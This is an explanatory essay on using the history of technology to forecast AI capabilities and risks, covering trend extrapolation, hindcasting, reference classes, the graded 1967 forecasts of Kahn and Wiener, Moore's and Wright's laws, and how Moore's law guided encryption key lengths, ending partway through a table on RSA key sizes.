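# Using the history of computing and AI to anticipate future risks

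## How a record of past technology becomes a forecast of risk

People who try to anticipate what future artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do, and what harm may follow, have little direct evidence, so many of them turn to history. They draw on decades of measurements of computer hardware, the earlier ups and downs of AI research, and the spread of technologies such as electricity through whole economies. The practice is older than the worry about AI. Technology forecasting became an organised activity after the Second World War, when the US armed forces wanted to know what science would make possible, and companies and civilian agencies took it up widely in the 1970s.

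Forecasters infer the future from the past in three ways. They may fit a curve to past measurements and extend it, place the technology in a sequence of stages or a recurring cycle and expect the next phase, or find a past case that resembles the present one and expect a similar outcome. People freely combine these methods, but each depends on a different assumption and can go wrong even when the historical facts are correct.

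### Extending a measured curve

*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) describes trend extrapolation as finding the line or curve that best fits the historical data, then continuing it into the future. For example, according to *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015), the price of solar photovoltaic modules fell by about 10% a year on average after 1980 and stood at $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. If that rate continued for ten years, the price would fall to about $0.29 per watt.

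The calculation works without any knowledge of silicon, factories or subsidies, provided that whatever drove the price down before 2013 continues to act in the same way afterwards. Every extrapolation makes this kind of assumption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and the researchers checked, states that extrapolation cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

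The forecaster also has to choose the shape of the curve. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, so it has a constant doubling time, as in Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Logistic growth, or an S-curve, starts out almost exactly like exponential growth, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. Here are three invented quantities that all start at 1 and all reach about 2 after a year:

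| Year | Linear (adds 1 a year) | Exponential (doubles every year) | Logistic (ceiling of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 16 | 32,768 | 970 |

In year 5 the exponential and logistic figures differ by about 3%, which ordinary measurement error could easily hide. Ten years later they differ by a factor of 34. Someone with only the first five years of data could not tell which curve the data followed. Forecasters have long disputed which of the two shapes technological growth follows. According to Tsai and colleagues, successful extrapolation depends on choosing a suitable curve, and they found no method that the field accepts as generally superior.

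Measured costs also scatter around the exponential trend p(t) = p(0)·e^(μt), where p(0) is the starting cost and μ is the yearly rate of change, which is negative when the technology gets cheaper. The usual approach fits a line to the logarithm of the cost and treats any deviation as temporary, so a bad year doesn't move the line. Farmer and Lafond instead treat each deviation as permanent. In their model, y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t), this year's log cost y(t) is last year's plus the drift μ and a random shock n(t). The forecast therefore starts from the latest observed cost, and its expected error grows with each year ahead because the shocks add up. They found this model more accurate on average, especially over short periods.

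### Forecasting a past that has already happened

Waiting ten years to see whether a forecast comes true is slow, so researchers test forecasting methods with hindcasts. The researcher picks a past date, hides everything after it, makes the forecast the method would have given on that date, and scores it against what happened. The researcher then repeats the test with other dates.

Farmer and Lafond tested a forecasting method on cost records for 53 technologies. Many of the records had only 15 or 20 data points, too few to judge the method, so they pooled the forecast errors across technologies. This required assuming that all technologies follow the same kind of random process, each with its own drift and volatility. They could then use the measured errors to estimate the uncertainty of new forecasts. For example, they estimated a roughly 5% chance that solar modules would cost at least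 as much in 2030 as in 2013. Some of the records contain breaks in an established trend. The pooled errors include those caused by the breaks, which were neither large nor common enough to ruin the forecasts. This is decent evidence for extrapolating costs, but it is not evidence about the abilities of machines, or about accidents and attacks, because Farmer and Lafond tested only unit costs.

A good fit to past data doesn't show that a curve will forecast well, because a flexible enough curve can fit any data. Take the first five figures of the doubling series, for years 0 to 4: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. A polynomial with powers of time up to the fourth passes through all five exactly, and so does an exponential. For year 10, the polynomial gives 386 and the exponential gives 1,024. If a measurement error had turned the 16 into 17, a polynomial refitted to pass through all five figures would give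 596 for year 10, a rise of 54%. The forecast from an exponential refitted to the same data (by least squares on the logarithms) would rise by about 12%. Statisticians call the polynomial's problem overfitting, which means that the curve follows chance errors in the data as well as the underlying pattern.

In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober use the same idea to explain why successful prediction seems to confirm a theory more than accommodation, which means building the theory around observations already in hand. It is unsurprising that a theory fits the observations used to build it. They suggest that accommodation is defective only when the method of fitting doesn't guard against overfitting. Philosophers still disagree about whether evidence in general confirms a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it, according to the Stanford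 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018).

Forecasters can test a method on data that was not used to fit it. A textbook section, *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, recommends holding back typically about 20% of the data for this test. The held-back data should ideally cover a period at least as long as the furthest forecast. Farmer and Lafond cite several studies in which error ranges were too narrow when they were calculated from how well a model fit known data.

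A hindcast is still weaker evidence than a forecast published in advance, because the researcher knows how things turned out and may unintentionally choose technologies or methods that fit the outcome.

### Stages and cycles

Arguments from stages drop the curve and use only the order of events. They assume that new technologies go through the same phases as earlier ones. One example is the hype cycle, in which expectations about a new technology soar, collapse into disillusionment, and later recover. A forecaster who accepts this pattern and judges that enthusiasm for AI is near its peak will expect a slump next, and can point to the AI winters, periods when funding for AI and interest in it fell sharply. Sarma and colleagues mention the hype cycle and the economist Carlota Perez's work on cycles of innovation and deployment as literature that would become more relevant if AI progress stalled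 for a long time.

A sequence of stages does not show how long each stage will last. A slump might last two years or twenty. People who agree on the sequence can also disagree about where AI stands in it, since a peak is hard to recognise until it has passed. Overfitting is a problem too. Whoever drew up the stages probably knew the cases beforehand and could place the boundaries to fit them, so the fit is weak evidence for the sequence. Testing it on a technology that came along afterwards would be more informative.

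### Similar cases and reference classes

An argument from a single past case assumes that the new case shares whatever caused the outcome in the old one. For example, Sarma and colleagues suggest that AI's economic effects might lag far behind its capabilities, because productivity gains across US manufacturing trailed the first adoption of electric power by two to four decades. They also give reasons to doubt the comparison: software spreads through cloud computing almost at once, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

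Which side is right depends on why the factories were slow. If the delay came from installing motors and wiring, software has little in common with them. But if it came from reorganising the work, software could face a similar delay however quickly people sign up. The fact that both technologies are useful nearly everywhere doesn't show which side is right.

A single case is weak evidence for a forecast, so forecasters often collect many cases, called a reference class, and measure how often the outcome occurred among them. This helps correct for optimism, because people who look only at the details of their own project tend to underestimate its cost and duration. But every case belongs to many reference classes. An airliner belongs to the class of all aircraft, the class of its own model, and the class of planes its operator has flown in the past ten years, and these classes have different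 crash rates.

A forecast can depend heavily on which category a technology is placed in, as the energy prices that Farmer and Lafond compare show. The price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. Nuclear power, which was also new in the 1950s, became two or three times more expensive. Solar modules became about 2,330 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013. Solar cells found their first practical use in 1958, on the satellite Vanguard I. A forecaster that year who classed them as sources of electricity would have been wrong about their future price by a factor of more than a thousand. Classing them as mass-produced electronic components might have worked better, but there was no statistical rule by which anyone in 1958 could have chosen that category.

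A narrower reference class contains cases more like the one being forecast, but fewer of them. AI could be grouped with other software, with general-purpose technologies (those that, like electricity, are used across most of the economy and prompt further invention), or with earlier waves of AI research. To choose among these, a forecaster has to judge which features drive the outcome.

### From capability to harm

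Even if one of these methods correctly forecasts what AI systems will be able to do, such as how long a task they can complete, that is not yet a forecast of risk. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists from when widely used products include it, and both from when society measurably changes. They note that a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be correct. The gaps between these stages need not be long, and a dangerous capability can matter before many people have it.

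In safety engineering, risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls capabilities "sources of risks, not risks themselves". *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, likewise separates latent capabilities from actual economic or physical damage and calls for explicit models of the causal steps between them. For deliberate misuse, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the number of attackers (people or groups), the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does.

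A slightly longer chain runs from capability through access, use, exposure and safeguards to harm. Take an invented case, an AI system that can write a certain kind of malicious software, and suppose that the forecaster is unsure of every step by a factor of two in either direction:

| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: chance that such a system exists next year | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
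| Access: criminal groups that can obtain it | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| Use: attacks per group per year | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Exposure: share of attacks that reach a vulnerable target | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Safeguards: share of those that defences fail to stop | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Harm: damage per successful attack | $0.5 million | $1 million | $2 million |

Multiplying the central figures gives $8 million of expected damage a year. The low figures give $125,000 and the high ones give $512 million, about four thousand times as much, even though the high figure for each step is at most four times the low one.

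Those extremes occur only if every guess is wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, some cancel. If we also treat each low-to-high range as a 90% interval on a logarithmic scale, which is a rough approximation, the 90% interval for the total runs from about $1.5 million to $44 million, a thirtyfold spread. Murray and colleagues do this kind of calculation by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each factor from its range and multiplies the values to produce a distribution of results.

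If the forecaster knew for certain that the system would exist, the central estimate would rise to $20 million, but the spread would narrow only from 30-fold to about 22-fold, because most of the uncertainty is about things other than the technology.

The errors are probably not independent, either. A system that turns out stronger than expected might attract more criminals, let each of them attack more often, and get past more defences, which would compound the errors. Defenders might also use it, which would reduce the risk. Touzet and colleagues criticise published work on quantifying AI risk for tending to overlook such dependencies.

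The total also includes risk that existed before AI, since criminals were already attacking. Murray and colleagues therefore first estimate a baseline with little or no AI, using historical frequencies, case studies and incident reports. They then ask experts how each factor would change if a model could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. In one check, they included three false probabilities among the twelve they gave a cybersecurity expert to assess, and he objected to all three. This result is encouraging but comes from only one reviewer. They acknowledge that data on realised harm from AI are too scarce to validate such models properly, and they do not claim that the method works for diffuse risks such as labour-market disruption, where damage builds up through cascading effects over time.

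## Forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000

In 1967 the physicist and nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and the sociologist Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*. The book came out of the Hudson Institute, a policy research centre Kahn had co-founded, and listed one hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Several people have since graded the list. Because Kahn and Wiener wrote it before the outcome was known, they could not have fitted it to the outcome, even by accident, as can happen with a hindcast.

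*The Next Thirty-Three Years*, an article by Kahn and Wiener (1967), printed nearly the same list and described how they worked. They started from thirteen long-running trends, such as urbanisation and the accumulation of scientific knowledge, and assumed that these would continue. They also projected population and national income. They called the result a "surprise-free" projection, but added that thirty-three years without surprises would be very surprising. Four other people sent in suggestions for the technology list, and the article gives no measured growth rate for any item on it, so the list is closer to informed guesses than to trend extrapolation.

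### How the list scored

In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts from industry and universities independently grade the hundred items. A grade of 1 meant a truly remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good prediction that had come true, 3 something that might still happen, 4 a plain mistake, and 5 "What were they thinking?" An item passed if its average grade was 2 or lower.

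About 45% of the forecasts passed, according to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016), a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The four best-rated items included "pervasive business use of computers" (item 74), direct satellite broadcasts to home receivers (item 82), and inexpensive high-capacity communication, both worldwide and local (item 71). The four worst included human hibernation, which appears twice on the list, once for hours or days and once for months or years.

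The pass mark is odd because the scale combines whether a prediction came true with how impressive it was, so an impressive prediction could pass with weaker agreement. If seven experts gave an item a 2 and one gave it a 3, the average would be 2.125 and the item would fail, although seven of the eight thought it had happened. If four gave it a 1 and four gave it a 3, it would pass, although only half the panel thought it had happened. Muehlhauser notes that averaging such grades is technically improper, though he guesses that it made little difference to the overall result.

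The experts differed greatly in how many items they thought had come true. They agreed most on plainly worded items, such as the satellite broadcasts, and least on ones like "new techniques for keeping physically fit", which almost anything could satisfy. Still, the overall share that came true looks fairly stable. Andy Hines, who teaches forecasting at the University of Houston, graded the hundred items and judged that 49% had clearly occurred by 2000, with another 25% close. He had just reread Albright's article, so his figure is not fully independent.

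Whether 45% is a bad score depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that one could find a responsible opinion giving each item a "great likelihood" of success before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these opinions. They may have meant that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred items to come true, or that they gave most items a good chance, which Muehlhauser puts at perhaps 65 to 90%. He leans towards the stronger reading because they also list 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they call "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". That range runs from odds of 1:5 to 5:1, or probabilities of 17% to 83%, so they should have given every item on the main list a probability above 83%.

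On that reading, Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident, and even counting all of Hines's near misses as hits gives a hit rate of only 74%. On the weaker reading, a generous grader could excuse them. They wrote in the book that they weren't trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, but Muehlhauser finds hundreds of statements in it that are hard to read as anything but predictions.

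He also points out that nobody in 1967 asked other experts how likely they thought the same hundred innovations were. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of the 45% was due to skill, and regrading the forecasts wouldn't help.

### Why the computing items did better

Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields and found that about 80% of those in computers and communication had come true, compared with 50% or less in every other field. He asked whether drivers such as Moore's law had made this field more predictable. On this explanation, the important trends in cost and capability were already visible in 1967. Someone who expected computers to keep getting cheaper could predict that many more businesses would buy them, without knowing how engineers would lower the price.

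The gap is probably real. By a rough count, 15 to 20 of the hundred items concern computers or communication, so changing the verdict on one item moves the field's score by five to seven points. If the field scored 80% and the whole list 45%, the remaining items scored a little under 40%. Even if three of the field's successes were counted as failures, it would still score at least 60%. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) used a different set of forecasts and also found that those about computers, and those about autonomous or robotic technologies, were more accurate than the rest, though nothing in the data explained why.

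Albright's explanation is plausible but unproven, and there are at least two others. One is that the computing items were easy to satisfy. Large companies already used computers in 1967, and "pervasive business use" sets no threshold. Item 76 predicted widespread use of computers for "intellectual and professional assistance" and then listed translation, teaching, medical diagnosis, traffic control, design and several other tasks, ending with a role, "to some degree", as a general intellectual collaborator. A grader has to give the whole item a single mark, although by 2000 computers did a great deal of design and calculation and very little collaborating. The prediction about collaboration would get a much better mark in 2026, so it was a decent forecast that expected the change too early.

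The other rival explanation is that computers needed less permission. One of the four worst-rated items was the use of nuclear explosives for mining, excavation and power generation. The explosives existed in 1967 and could move earth, but governments and the public would have had to accept their use. Kahn and Wiener anticipated this kind of obstacle and put the item in a group of 25 where, they said, many people would want government policy to restrain or discourage innovation. Most of the computing items were outside that group, and a business could buy a computer without seeking government or public approval.

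The nuclear item failed for a different reason from hibernation, which nobody learned to do. The list mixes forecasts of what will be possible with forecasts of what people will adopt. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) treats the two differently. For example, she counts a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 as correct, because someone had built one, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then as wrong.

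Adoption can also take forms that forecasters didn't expect. Item 75 was shared computers that homes and businesses could use "on a metered basis", roughly as they buy electricity. Item 84 was home computers that would "run" the household and communicate with the outside world. By 2000 many households in rich countries owned a computer and used it to go online, but few let it run the house, and most of the processing happened on their own machine. A forecaster could have predicted from the trend in the cost of computing that homes would be able to afford computers, but not what people would do with them.

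### Warnings about computers

Kahn and Wiener did consider possible harms. The group of 25 controversial items includes the centralisation "or automatic interconnection" of personal and business information in high-speed computers (item 29), and other new techniques for "surveillance, monitoring, and control of individuals and organizations" (item 30). Their worries about the group as a whole included loss of privacy, excessive governmental or private power over individuals, and dangerously vulnerable centralised systems.

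Wiener returned to the subject in a talk in Washington in March 1968. According to a newspaper report quoted in Ghosts of DC's *A Fascinating Look Back at the Democratic Women's Club in 1968*, he warned that privacy would suffer as computers collected and distributed information at a central facility, such as the National Data Center then under discussion.

Albright's panel graded only whether innovations had arrived, so these warnings of harm have no score to compare with the 80%. They look broadly right, because by 2000 banks, credit agencies, shops and governments held computer records on most people in rich countries and exchanged many of them. This fits "automatic interconnection" better than Wiener's single central facility. Anyone who had acted on the warning by blocking one government data centre would therefore have done little about the thousands of private databases.

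The warnings were also too vague to grade properly. Kahn and Wiener named a capability and a kind of harm, but not who would hold the records, what they would do with them, or how many people would suffer and how badly. Others at the time were no more specific. Gizmodo's *Enjoy Your Privacy, It'll Be Gone in a Few Years* discusses a 1967 press report in which the law professor Harry Kalven feared that technical inventiveness might have ended privacy by 2000. The article finds it unclear whether the threat was supposed to come from cameras, the government or the neighbours.

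It is also easy to remember only the warnings that came true. In the same talk, Wiener listed a nuclear attack on a city by organised crime or a "psychopathic intellectual", and the question of whether someone with a transplanted brain should be allowed to vote. Fewer than ten countries had nuclear weapons by the 1990s, although Kahn and Wiener had thought as many as fifty might, according to *The Shape of Tomorrow*, Time's review of the book.

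In the article, Kahn and Wiener mention that computers could help detect crime, but never that people could use them to commit it. They foresaw that central systems would be vulnerable, but did not describe anyone attacking them through other computers. A forecaster could get most of the computing items right and still miss this kind of harm, because it depended on what hostile people would do with machines that everyone else found useful.

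### Larger samples

One list can't show which ways of forecasting work. Fye and colleagues examined 300 technology forecasts and tested whether nine attributes affected accuracy. Only the method and how far ahead the forecast was made had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts more accurate than long-range ones. Experts had the most forecasts that eventually came true, but quantitative forecasts had the right date more often. They concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best for predicting when.

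Mullins, an engineer at the consultancy that had run that project, repeated the exercise for forecasts of ten years or more, on subjects from population to space technology. Her team extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000 and could check 435 of them against what happened. They allowed each forecast an error of up to 30% of its length, so a thirty-year forecast could be nine years out and still succeed. If a forecast gave a range of dates, the event had to fall within it. Under these rules, 12 of 32 forecasts from *The Year 2000* succeeded, or 38%, close to the 35% for the whole sample.

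The results by method below leave out twelve forecasts that Mullins dropped as outliers, and two methods with eight or fewer forecasts each. The percentages for events that happened at all are calculated from her counts.

| Method | Forecasts | Happened at all | Happened on time | Average error in date, if it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 78 | 67% | 49% | 5.4 years |
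| Qualitative trend analysis | 36 | 69% | 42% | 7.3 years |
| Models | 107 | 59% | 38% | 5.0 years |
| Gaming and scenarios | 128 | 50% | 31% | 6.7 years |
| Expert sourcing | 58 | 33% | 17% | 10.1 years |

Here the experts did worst at predicting both whether and when events would happen, which contradicts the division of labour that Fye and colleagues proposed. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from one report, which Gordon and Helmer wrote for RAND in 1964, so the poor score may reflect that report more than experts in general. Some of its forecasts were strange. One was that soldiers would carry a lightweight, rocket-type weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had been in use since 1942. All the qualitative trend forecasts came from one NASA document, and the quantitative ones came from only three documents.

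Mullins also concluded that every method beats an uninformed guess, which she estimated would be right 21% of the time. Her test doesn't support this for experts. She assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing and looked for strong evidence that it was worse. Expert sourcing scored 17%, but with only 58 forecasts the shortfall could have been chance. The test therefore failed to show that experts are worse than guessing, which isn't evidence that they are better. For trend analysis, models and scenarios, the margins are large enough to support her conclusion.

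Mullins found that longer forecasts were no less accurate. Forecasts of ten years succeeded 34% of the time and those of more than twenty years 37% of the time, whereas Fye and colleagues had found that accuracy fell with distance. But Mullins had no short forecasts to compare, and her 30% margin allows more years of error for longer forecasts. The success rate could therefore stay constant even if the predicted dates got steadily worse.

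### Futurists who grade themselves

Professional futurists often report much higher scores than any of these. Hines reviewed the forecasts he and his colleagues had made and says they were about 67% accurate. The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil has claimed 86%, counting 115 of his 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two.

The programmer and blogger Dan Luu checked a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions that the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had cited in support of the 86% accuracy figure, and arrived at 7%. Luu had gone through Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and picked ones whose predictions were old enough to judge. None scored well, with the physicist Michio Kaku at 3% and Patrick Dixon at 10%. Luu could not give Alvin Toffler or John Naisbitt a percentage because most of their predictions were too vague.

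The gap between 7% and 86% comes mostly from how people grade, not from forecasting skill. Luu accuses Kurzweil of rounding up in his own favour, and cites his 2001 claim that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within a decade. The actual rise was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. But Luu is a severe grader who worked alone, and a panel would probably have given a score above 7%. I trust his account of particular mistakes more than his percentages.

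An accuracy rate also means little without some measure of how hard the predictions were. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, because Caplan mostly bets against other people's rash predictions and makes very cautious ones himself. The programmer Steve Yegge got 50% on more ambitious predictions about his own industry.

Luu thinks that the better forecasters knew their subject deeply and learned from earlier mistakes, while the poor ones applied a few big ideas to everything. He admits that he chose the better ones from memory because they had decent records, so the comparison can't prove the point. His best evidence is about computer chips. Around 2000, Kurzweil fitted a curve to the history of computing and expected faster than exponential growth. Luu says that people who followed chip manufacturing already expected that shrinking transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains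 in speed, and that this was being taught in undergraduate classes.

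## Moore's law and the choice of encryption key lengths

If Albright was right, the 1967 computing forecasts did well because of a trend that Gordon Moore had already measured. Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, reported in 1965 that the number of components on the most economical chips had roughly doubled every year. He had about five data points, and he extended the trend by ten years, from around 60 components per chip to 65,000.

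In 1975 Moore, by then at Intel, found that the industry had stayed close to his forecast of yearly doubling, but he expected growth to slow. Past growth had come from larger chips, finer features and cleverer layouts, and he thought designers had little wasted space left to recover. He now forecast a doubling every two years from about 1980. Over a decade, that would multiply the number of components per chip by 32, compared with 1,024 for yearly doubling. People also quote a figure of 18 months, which Farmer and Lafond give as the doubling time of computing speed. Speed rose along with the number of components because smaller transistors also switch faster.

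The two-year rule has held up well. Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,300 transistors in 1971 and Nvidia's H100 had 80 billion in 2022, or 25 doublings in 51 years. Some of that growth came from making chips bigger. The H100 has nearly 70 times the area of the 1971 chip, and the number of transistors per square millimetre doubled only about every 2.7 years.

### What kept the trend going

For about thirty years, chips got faster as their transistors shrank. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM had shown in 1974 that a smaller transistor can run at a proportionally lower voltage, so a chip could hold more transistors and run them faster without getting hotter. Around 2005, engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, because very small transistors leak current even when they are off. Clock speeds stalled at a few gigahertz, and manufacturers put several processors on each chip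 instead. In 2015 Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said new generations of its chips were arriving closer to every two and a half years than every two.

Someone trying out encryption keys can divide the work among any number of processors with almost no loss of efficiency. But a program whose steps must run one after another gains little from extra processors, so the transistor count was a poor guide to its speed after 2005.

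Even while Moore's law held steady, sustaining it took more and more researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) treats the law as constant growth of about 35% a year and estimates the number of researchers behind it by dividing the chip industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers. By 2014, doubling the density of a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher's contribution fell by about 7% a year.

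Transistor counts did not reveal the fall in research productivity, because they stayed on a fairly straight line while the effort behind them multiplied. If companies stopped adding researchers and productivity kept falling at the same rate, growth would halve in about ten years. This calculation is crude, partly because productivity might fall more slowly if chips improved more slowly. But it suggests that a forecaster who extends Moore's law is also assuming that the industry will keep increasing its research spending.

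### How far a cost forecast can miss

Farmer and Lafond model each year's log cost as the previous year's plus a drift μ and a random shock, which lets a forecaster calculate the likely error of such an extrapolation. Given m yearly changes in log cost, the best estimate of μ is their average, and the forecast for τ years ahead is today's log cost plus τ times that average.

The forecast can miss for two reasons. One is the shocks still to come. If they are independent and have standard deviation K, their sum over τ years has variance K²τ. The forecaster may also have the drift wrong. An average of m changes has variance K²/m, and the mistake repeats every year, so after τ years it contributes K²τ²/m. Adding the two and taking the square root gives the standard deviation of the forecast error:

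K × √(τ + τ²/m)

When the forecast covers as many years as the data, the two sources of error contribute equally. In longer forecasts, uncertainty about the true rate contributes more.

Suppose a technology has μ = −0.30, so that its cost halves about every 2.3 years, K = 0.2, and 20 yearly changes on record. Over the next ten years, its log cost should fall by 3.0, making it about 20 times cheaper. The standard deviation is 0.2 × √(10 + 100/20), or 0.77. A 95% range, which extends 1.96 standard deviations either way, runs from about 4 to 92 times cheaper.

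Farmer and Lafond's own tests show that this range is too narrow. They ran 6,391 hindcasts on their 53 technologies, each based on only six years of costs and reaching up to 20 years ahead. The squared errors grew with distance as the formula predicts, but on average they were about twice the predicted size. A year of unusually fast or slow improvement tended to be followed by another of the same kind, so errors compounded more than they would if the yearly shocks were independent. Farmer and Lafond added a term in which a share θ of each year's shock also affects the following year, and θ = 0.63 matched the errors well.

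| What the range allows for | 95% range after ten years |
|---|---|
| Future shocks only, with the true drift known | 6 to 69 times cheaper |
| Future shocks and an estimated drift | 4 to 92 times cheaper |
| The same, with a carry-over of 0.63 | 2.6 to 154 times cheaper |

The last row is the most realistic, though there are reasons to be careful with it. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it fitted the errors they were trying to explain. When they estimated the carry-over from the technologies' own records, the average was about 0.25, which their tests rejected as too small. So 0.63 may be making up for other faults in the model. They also found that progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted in forecasts of more than about eleven years.

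The choice of technologies is a bigger concern. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13, including nuclear electricity and crude oil, because their costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount over the whole record. A forecaster partway through that record could not have known which to drop. The hindcasts therefore measure how far costs depart from the trend in technologies that keep improving, but not the risk of picking one that doesn't.

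Still, most trend forecasts are tested much less well than this. Tsai and colleagues read the full text of 327 papers on extrapolating technology trends and found that only 25 described their methods and data clearly and checked their forecasts against held-back data.

### Time or experience?

Moore's law relates cost to time, although the passage of time does not itself make anything cheaper. Wright's law, an older rule that the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, relates cost to experience. Unit cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles.

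*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six proposed laws by hindcasting on 62 technologies, and Wright's law performed best. Farmer and Lafond later described the same comparison as roughly a tie between Wright's law and Moore's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) compared the two again on 51 technologies and found Wright's law only slightly better, mainly at the longest forecast horizons, where there were few forecasts. The test also favoured Wright's law by supplying it with the true future production figures, which a real forecaster would not have.

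The two laws agree so closely because production usually grows exponentially too. Cumulative production grows even more smoothly, since one bad year hardly changes a total built up over decades. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate r, and log cost changes by ω for each unit of log cumulative production, then log cost changes by ω × r every year, which is Moore's law with μ = ωr. For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues estimated ω at −0.380 and r at 0.318. The product is −0.121, the same as the yearly drift they measured directly.

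Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts if production departs from its trend. If a trade war cut chip production sharply, for example, costs would fall more slowly under Wright's law but at the same rate as before under Moore's law. Past data can't settle which law is right, because production has rarely departed far enough from its trend, and because production may have grown partly as a result of lower prices, which lead people to buy more. A Moore's law forecast is reasonable for business as usual, but much less so for a decade of unprecedented changes in government policy or markets.

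### One more bit for every doubling

Cryptographers were among the first to use the hardware trend to anticipate a danger. An attacker with no better method can try every possible key. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each additional bit doubles the work. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, one extra bit cancels what an attacker with a fixed budget gains in that time. To protect a message for twenty years, the designer therefore adds 20/1.5 ≈ 13.3 bits. With a doubling time of two years, ten bits would be enough.

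Matt Blaze, Whitfield Diffie and five other specialists applied this reasoning in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (1996). A symmetric cipher uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt a message. The US government's standard one, DES, had 56-bit keys. The paper estimated what attackers could build on various budgets, up to an intelligence agency that spent $300 million on custom chips and could find a DES key in 12 seconds. The same machine would take about 73 days to find a 75-bit key. The paper recommended at least 75 bits immediately and at least 90 for new systems that had to protect information for the next 20 years. The 15 extra bits more than cover the 13.3 doublings.

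In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, proved that the threat to DES was real with a machine that cost less than $250,000 and found a DES key in 56 hours. Blaze and his co-authors had expected a corporate department with $300,000 to find one in three hours. The machine would have needed about nine days to try every key, so they had overestimated such an attacker's speed by a factor of several dozen, which is an error of only five or six bits of key length.

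The twenty years covered by the advice ended in 2016, so we can check it. By early that year, the computers that maintain the digital currency Bitcoin were together making about 10¹⁸ guesses a second at a puzzle, work roughly comparable to trying keys. At that rate, trying every 75-bit key would take about ten hours, and trying every 90-bit key about 39 years, so 75 bits would have become unsafe but 90 was enough.

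This success came partly from how easily designers could add a safety margin. In the worked example above, the top of the widest range is almost eight times the central forecast, but three extra bits cover that difference because they multiply the attacker's work by eight. Extra bits also cost the user very little. The US government's replacement for DES, adopted in 2001, has keys of at least 128 bits. At 18 months per doubling, the 38 bits beyond 90 would last another 57 years. With that much margin, designers hardly need an accurate forecast. Few other defences against technological risk can be strengthened this quickly for so little money.

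### The projection for RSA

Public-key encryption lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. One widely used system, RSA, depends on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a very large number. RSA needs much longer keys than symmetric encryption because attackers have faster methods than trying every possible factor. According to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026), the best known attack by ordinary computers on a 2,048-bit RSA number takes about 2¹¹² operations. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) therefore rates a 2,048-bit RSA key as equivalent to a 112-bit symmetric key. It rates a 3,072-bit RSA key as equivalent to a 128-bit symmetric key, so in this range a designer must add about 64 bits to an RSA key to double the attacker's work.

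Mathematicians may also find faster ways to factor. Arjen Lenstra and Eric Verheul, in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (2001), added this to the projection. They assumed that DES had been adequate in 1982, that computing power per dollar doubled every 18 months, and that attackers' budgets doubled every ten years. For RSA they assumed as well that better methods would halve the work of factoring every 18 months. Their recommendations can be set beside the largest RSA numbers that anyone had publicly factored at about the same date:

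| Year | Recommended symmetric key | Recommended RSA number | Largest publicly factored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 70 bits | 952 bits | 512 bits (1999) |
| 2010 | 78 bits | 1,369 bits | 768 bits (2009) |
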